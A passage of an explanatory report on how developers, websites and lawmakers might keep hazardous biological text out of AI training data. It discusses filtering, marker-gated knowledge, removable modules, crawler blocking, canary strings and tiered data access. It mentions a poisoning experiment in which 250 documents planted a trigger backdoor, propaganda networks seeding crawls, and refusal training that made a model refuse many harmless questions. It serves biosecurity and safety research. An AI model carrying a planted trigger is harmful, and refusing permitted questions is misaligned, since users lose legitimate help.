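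These models also did little reasoning. They mostly predicted the next token, filled in missing parts of a protein or picked an answer from a list. A model that can spend hours on a scientific problem, run calculations and test its ideas might fill in gaps that a small model cannot. For the strongest models, O'Brien's worry is therefore more persuasive than the scaling results, at least until someone filters such a model and tests it with access to its tools.

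### Marking knowledge instead of removing it

Some researchers think developers should teach models hazardous material and control when the models use it. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, put a special marker before hazardous sentences during further training. They then taught the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. The company running the model never supplies the marker to the public, and typing it did not help users get hazardous answers.

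In a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, with refusals counted as wrong answers. Average accuracy on biology, virology and general knowledge fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut WMDP-Bio accuracy to 1.9%, but it also cut that average to 47.9% because the model refused so many harmless questions. Lee and colleagues also found that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at distinguishing dangerous questions from closely related harmless ones.

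This is consistent with Rathi and Radford, whose models had to refuse a whole subject. Refusing only the hazardous questions within a subject is harder, and knowing the subject probably helps. However, Lee and colleagues compared their method with unlearning and refusal training, not with a model trained on filtered data. Their method also depends on the company keeping the model's parameters secret, because anyone who stole them would have a model that still contains the hazardous answers.

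Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a compromise called GRAM, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate module, a group of extra artificial neurons, to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, only the virology module changes. The developer can later delete the module or keep it for trusted users. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

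In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and was about as hard to reverse. This method would also suit open-weight models, because the developer could delete the module before releasing the parameters. Anthropic has not used GRAM in Claude and is not sure it ever will. For companies that run their own models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest the simpler arrangement of filtering the training data and letting the model consult a restricted database in trusted users' sessions. The model's ability to use text it never trained on would then be useful, though it is a weakness when anyone can supply the text.

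GRAM and filtering both require someone to decide which text belongs to the dangerous subject, and both work only if a model can do without knowledge of that subject. Anthropic acknowledges that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. For example, a model that understands how the immune system defeats a virus also knows something about how a virus might escape it.

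## Could websites and lawmakers keep hazardous text away from AI developers?

Websites can do little to keep a hazardous text out of training data, because a developer needs only one open copy and most site owners have no reason to hide theirs. Lawmakers could do more, either by restricting dangerous data before anyone publishes it or by requiring developers to filter what they collect. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers mentions filtering but doesn't require it.

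### One paper and six controls

Suppose a virologist publishes a free paper about a vaccine. One paragraph describes a laboratory step that would also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Within a year the open web has ten copies, including ones on the journal's site, in the university's repository, on a document-sharing site, on a student's blog and in a pirate library.

The journal or the university could disallow AI crawlers in robots.txt. Neither has much reason to, since scientists want readers and many funders insist on free access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 9.0% of popular education sites disallowed GPTBot in 2025. Someone would have to notice the paragraph before writing a rule for this paper alone, and the rule would then point anyone who reads the robots.txt file towards it.

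A network provider such as Cloudflare could block crawlers, but it acts for its customers, who mostly want to protect their revenue or cut server costs. Cloudflare designed its default block around pages with ads, so a university repository without ads would probably stay open to crawlers.

The journal's publisher could sue a developer for breaching its terms of service or infringing its copyright. Publishers usually want payment from such suits, so the publisher might settle by selling a licence, and the developer would then have the paper legally. Copyright also doesn't cover the laboratory step itself, and many free papers carry a licence that lets anyone copy them.

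In Europe the publisher could opt out, though again its main reason would be to sell licences. An opt-out also wouldn't stop university researchers or a developer that EU copyright law doesn't reach.

The developer's filter is the last of the six controls and the only one that normally depends on the paragraph's content. A developer has some reason to remove the paragraph, because a model that helped someone make a weapon would bring lawsuits, regulation and public anger. But filtering costs money and discards useful science, life scientists pay for models that can help with virology, and a competitor may not filter.

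### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose *k* websites each host a copy of the paper, and each independently blocks a crawler with probability *p*. The chance that they all block it is *p*^*k*. With ten copies and a 90% chance of a block at each site, that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the crawler finds at least one open copy about 65% of the time. For a 95% chance that all ten sites block it, each site would need to block with a probability of about 99.5%.

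Real sites are far from that. If two education sites each had an independent 9% chance of disallowing GPTBot, the chance that both did would be below 1%.

Websites don't decide independently, which can raise or lower the chance of closing every copy. If one network provider protected all ten sites through a single default setting with a 90% chance of being on, that chance would rise from 35% to 90%. But the pirate library wants its files to spread, and if it never blocks anyone, the chance is zero however careful the other nine sites are.

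Blocking AI developers from nine copies of a passage might still help a little, because models generally learn text less well when it appears less often in their training data. But most developers remove duplicates anyway, which makes the benefit smaller.

### Careful sites block more than careless ones

There is good evidence from news websites that refusals come mainly from publishers whose text a developer would want. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, for rules against 63 AI user agents. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one agent, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 agents on average, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

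The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has grown quickly. From September 2023 to May 2025, the share that disallowed an AI agent rose from 23% to nearly 60% among reputable sites and from 4.6% to 9.2% among misinformation sites.

These refusals could raise the share of misinformation in training data. In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites disallowed GPTBot. If no sites refused, a developer might collect 1,000 reputable pages and 100 misinformation pages, so that misinformation made up 9% of the total. If GPTBot complied with the refusals, and pages were disallowed at the same rates as sites, it would collect about 475 reputable pages and 95 misinformation pages, raising the share of misinformation to about 17%.

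That calculation leaves out blocks by servers, where the pattern is much less clear. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues visited sites using ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. Developers also hold old copies of web pages, buy licences from newspapers and filter for quality, so the study can't show how much misinformation reached any model.

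Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in robots.txt files. In their sample of 3,668 news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting disallowed GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Politically neutral outlets disallowed it far more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%). Both studies rely on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, so any errors in those ratings would affect both.

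False news and dangerous laboratory methods are different problems, but site owners' incentives are probably similar in both cases. A university worried about misuse might restrict its copy of the virologist's paper, but the owner of an extremist site would not, and might be pleased if a chatbot learned from it.

### Sites built for crawlers

Some propagandists seem to build websites mainly for machines to read. The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin sites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

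*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, traced these articles into Common Crawl. The network's robots.txt file points crawlers to a sitemap, a list of pages that makes a whole site easy to copy. Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

It is much less clear that these articles have changed any model. Even if all 40,000 were in a single crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it. DFRLab tested an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, using older propaganda because most of the Pravda articles appeared after the model's training data ended. Given the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce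 articles from another Russian site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run scripts, so it archived empty pages from a Chinese network whose articles loaded only after a browser ran one. A publisher could use such a script to hide a hazardous file from Common Crawl, but not from a crawler that uses a full browser.

DFRLab also cites an October 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model with 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing a model's answers about a war is probably harder, because thousands of other documents contradict the propaganda. There may be no documents that contradict a planted description of a rare laboratory method, so a few copies could have more effect.

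Audits of chatbots have produced conflicting results about the effect on answers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time. In a later study of 13 prompts, described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), only 5% of answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation. Chatbots that search the web can pick up such claims without having trained on them, so neither figure measures the effect of training.

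Developers can keep out a known network by excluding its web addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers filtered out domains on public and custom blacklists, domains under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. A list like this misses reposts on other sites. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examines the alternative of judging each page by its content. Trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. The best language model scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 only if a classifier finds every target and flags nothing else. Smaller models often confused pages about a narrative with pages that endorsed it. A filter for biological threats could make a similar mistake with a news story about a dangerous experiment.

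### Marking a document for exclusion

An author who wants developers to leave a single document out of their training data can put a canary string in it. This is a long, unique sequence of characters that developers can search for to find and discard any document containing it. Researchers introduced the idea in 2022 for BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models, because a model trained on a test's answers will get a misleadingly high score.

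*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a blog post, reports that several leading models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, have reproduced the BIG-bench string. They must have trained on text containing it, though that text could have been a discussion of the string rather than the tests. Google has chosen not to filter by canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google instead looks for the test questions, which also catches copies without the string. The commenter would have preferred to do both.

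A journal could add such a string to the virologist's paper. Exact copies would include it, but a blogger who summarised the method would leave it out. The string would also help people seeking hazardous research, because anyone who knew it could search for it online and get a list of papers that somebody thought too dangerous for an AI.

### Restricting data before publication

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the basic argument for acting earlier, which is that nobody can recall high-risk biological data once it is on the open web. The most detailed proposal comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort data about viruses into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities:

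| Level | Examples | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Measurements of traits such as which animals a virus can infect | People with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | Measurements of how viruses that infect people spread or cause disease | People with approval for a particular use |
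| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones | People who have passed advance screening |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer, which would run it on the data and release only checked results. They could not take away the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data. OpenSAFELY already gives researchers access to English health records in roughly this way, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such systems have not yet handled large AI training runs.

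The levels would apply only to newly created data. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would classify their data before collecting it. Committees would review the classifications by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the right to appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the US National Institutes of Health, where requests for human genetic data can take months and applicants have almost no way to appeal a refusal. The rules would also bind private laboratories, unlike many existing American biosafety rules, which apply only to institutions with government grants.

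Restricting the data would make a developer's filtering more durable. Maiwald and colleagues could restore their protein models' missing abilities for about $80 because they still had the sequences they had removed. Someone without the data would have to produce it in a laboratory, which takes money and skill. However, sequences of known viruses are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that models need detailed measurements to learn the most dangerous abilities, but note that some models already predict how well viruses reproduce from sequences alone. If larger models can learn those abilities without the measurements, the levels would need to be revised.

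According to Axios, more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, though Bloomfield and colleagues describe this more loosely as support for data controls at a 2025 conference. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also favours tiers but says it is still unclear how broad the restrictions need to be. Restrictions could do harm in an epidemic, when scientists everywhere need data quickly, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

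The levels cover datasets used to train specialised biology models. They would probably not cover an English paragraph in the virologist's paper, which is the kind of text a chatbot learns from. To keep that paragraph from AI developers, the journal would have to hold back part of the paper. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to omit details from two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The board dropped the request the following March after reading revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full. One difficulty was that nobody had a workable way to give the omitted details only to the scientists who needed them.

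*BioTIER* (2026) proposes something similar for chatbots. Developers would remove the most dangerous biological material from pretraining data and have their models refuse to discuss it with almost anyone. Verified scientists supervised by their institutions could ask about the next most dangerous category. Other fields already have systems for verifying researchers, but developers have not yet adopted them systematically for biosecurity.

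### Who should hold the list?

Developers could also share a list of known hazardous documents, as organisations already do with illegal images. But anyone planning an attack could use the list to find out what to read. Even a list of search terms is sensitive. Anthropic compiled a list of names connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, and a beginner could learn from it what to look up.

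Replacing each web address on a list of hazardous pages with a hash, a short code computed from the address, wouldn't keep the list secret. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses of pages it has copied. Someone could hash every address in the index, compare the results with the list, and recover the addresses of most of the hazardous pages that Common Crawl had visited.

A safer arrangement is for a trusted organisation to keep the list and answer queries. A developer would send a fingerprint of each document and receive only a yes or no. The organisation could limit how many queries it accepts from unknown users, but a real developer would need to check billions of documents. Developers may also dislike giving an outsider so much information about their training data. They could avoid this by running a shared classifier on their own computers, but a leaked classifier would help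 an attacker find hazardous text in a large archive.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the list wrongly included the engineer's guide to disinfecting wells, she would never know. The organisation could keep the addresses secret but publish its criteria and let an independent panel inspect a sample of its decisions.

### Must developers filter?

The closest European law comes to requiring developers to filter out hazardous text is the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It applies to developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Measure 5.1, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website, requires signatories to adopt safety measures that are appropriate and sufficiently robust against attacks such as fine-tuning. Filtering training data is the first of its eight examples, but the measure illustrates this with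 data that might give a model bad tendencies, not with weapons knowledge. A signatory could choose other measures and leave hazardous text in its training data.

The Code still gives regulators some leverage. Before releasing a model, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report describing all their safety measures and the limitations of each. They must also justify their conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Justifying that conclusion for an open-weight model could be difficult without filtering, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstands fine-tuning much longer than safeguards added later. But the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes the Code as voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the AI Act. The public may see only a summary of the report.

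Lawmakers could impose a firm duty by requiring developers to use an approved filter. An inspector could check whether the filter had run, but a developer might run it on web pages and still train on synthetic text that contains the same hazardous method. Random sampling of the training data, as in China's rules, would almost certainly miss that text.

The law could instead limit what the finished model knows. Inspectors would switch off its other safeguards and ask it hazardous questions, so it wouldn't matter how the text got in. This is the better test for the virologist's paragraph, but vaccine researchers would lose a knowledgeable assistant unless developers could offer them a separate version exempt from the limit.

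Ordering websites to take down hazardous text would be much harder in the United States, where the Constitution strongly protects publication. In March 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information and made the order pointless.

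### Could the same filter remove dissent?

In *Position*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. A filter that finds text about weapons can find text about a massacre if someone gives it different examples. The cases they cite from China include a "mainstream values corpus" that the Communist Party's newspaper developed for training. Of the methods they compare, filtering training data takes the most resources but changes a model most deeply.

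A censor can also influence models in other countries without anyone changing the models directly, because censored pages are missing from the training data. According to Ball and Hackemann, Western models withhold some political information when people write to them in simplified Chinese, partly because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

Even filters made without political intent can exclude people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined the C4 collection, whose makers dropped every document containing a word from a list of "bad" words, including "sex". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that such rules have disproportionately excluded text from and about minorities.

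Filtering differs from ordinary censorship because it leaves the page online, where anyone can read it, but this difference will matter less as more people get their information from chatbots. Defining the target narrowly is a better reply to the censorship objection. Lawmakers could limit a law to instructions for making weapons that cause mass casualties, publish that limit, and let courts hear challenges. Rathi and Radford showed that developers can remove individual words from training, so they need not discard a whole paper because of one paragraph.

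Refusing to develop filters would do little to help readers in China, where developers already use them. The greater danger is that a democratic government acquires the power to define hazardous text and later widens the definition. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop, but they call for outside audits and for competition among models from different makers, so that no single definition of hazardous text limits what everyone can ask.

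### Developers outside the rules

A developer that ignores European law can still copy the virologist's paper, train on it and publish the model's parameters. An attacker might need only one model trained on unfiltered data. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of filtering their data, the chance that all ten did so would be about 35%, as in the earlier calculation for copies.

But unlike copies of a paper, models differ in how much danger they add. A strong model that can guide a beginner through the method is more dangerous than a weak one that has memorised it, which adds little to what a search engine provides. Few companies can train the strongest models, and most of them want to sell in Europe or the United States. Rules for those companies could therefore delay the arrival of a strong model trained on the method, although the delay might be short because open-weight developers are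 only some months behind.

Restrictions on unpublished data would work against every developer, including those that ignore robots.txt, opt-outs and filtering rules, but the restrictions would depend on international agreement. If one country restricted access to its new measurements and a laboratory elsewhere posted similar ones, any crawler could collect the posted data. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want every country with significant biological laboratories to adopt similar rules.
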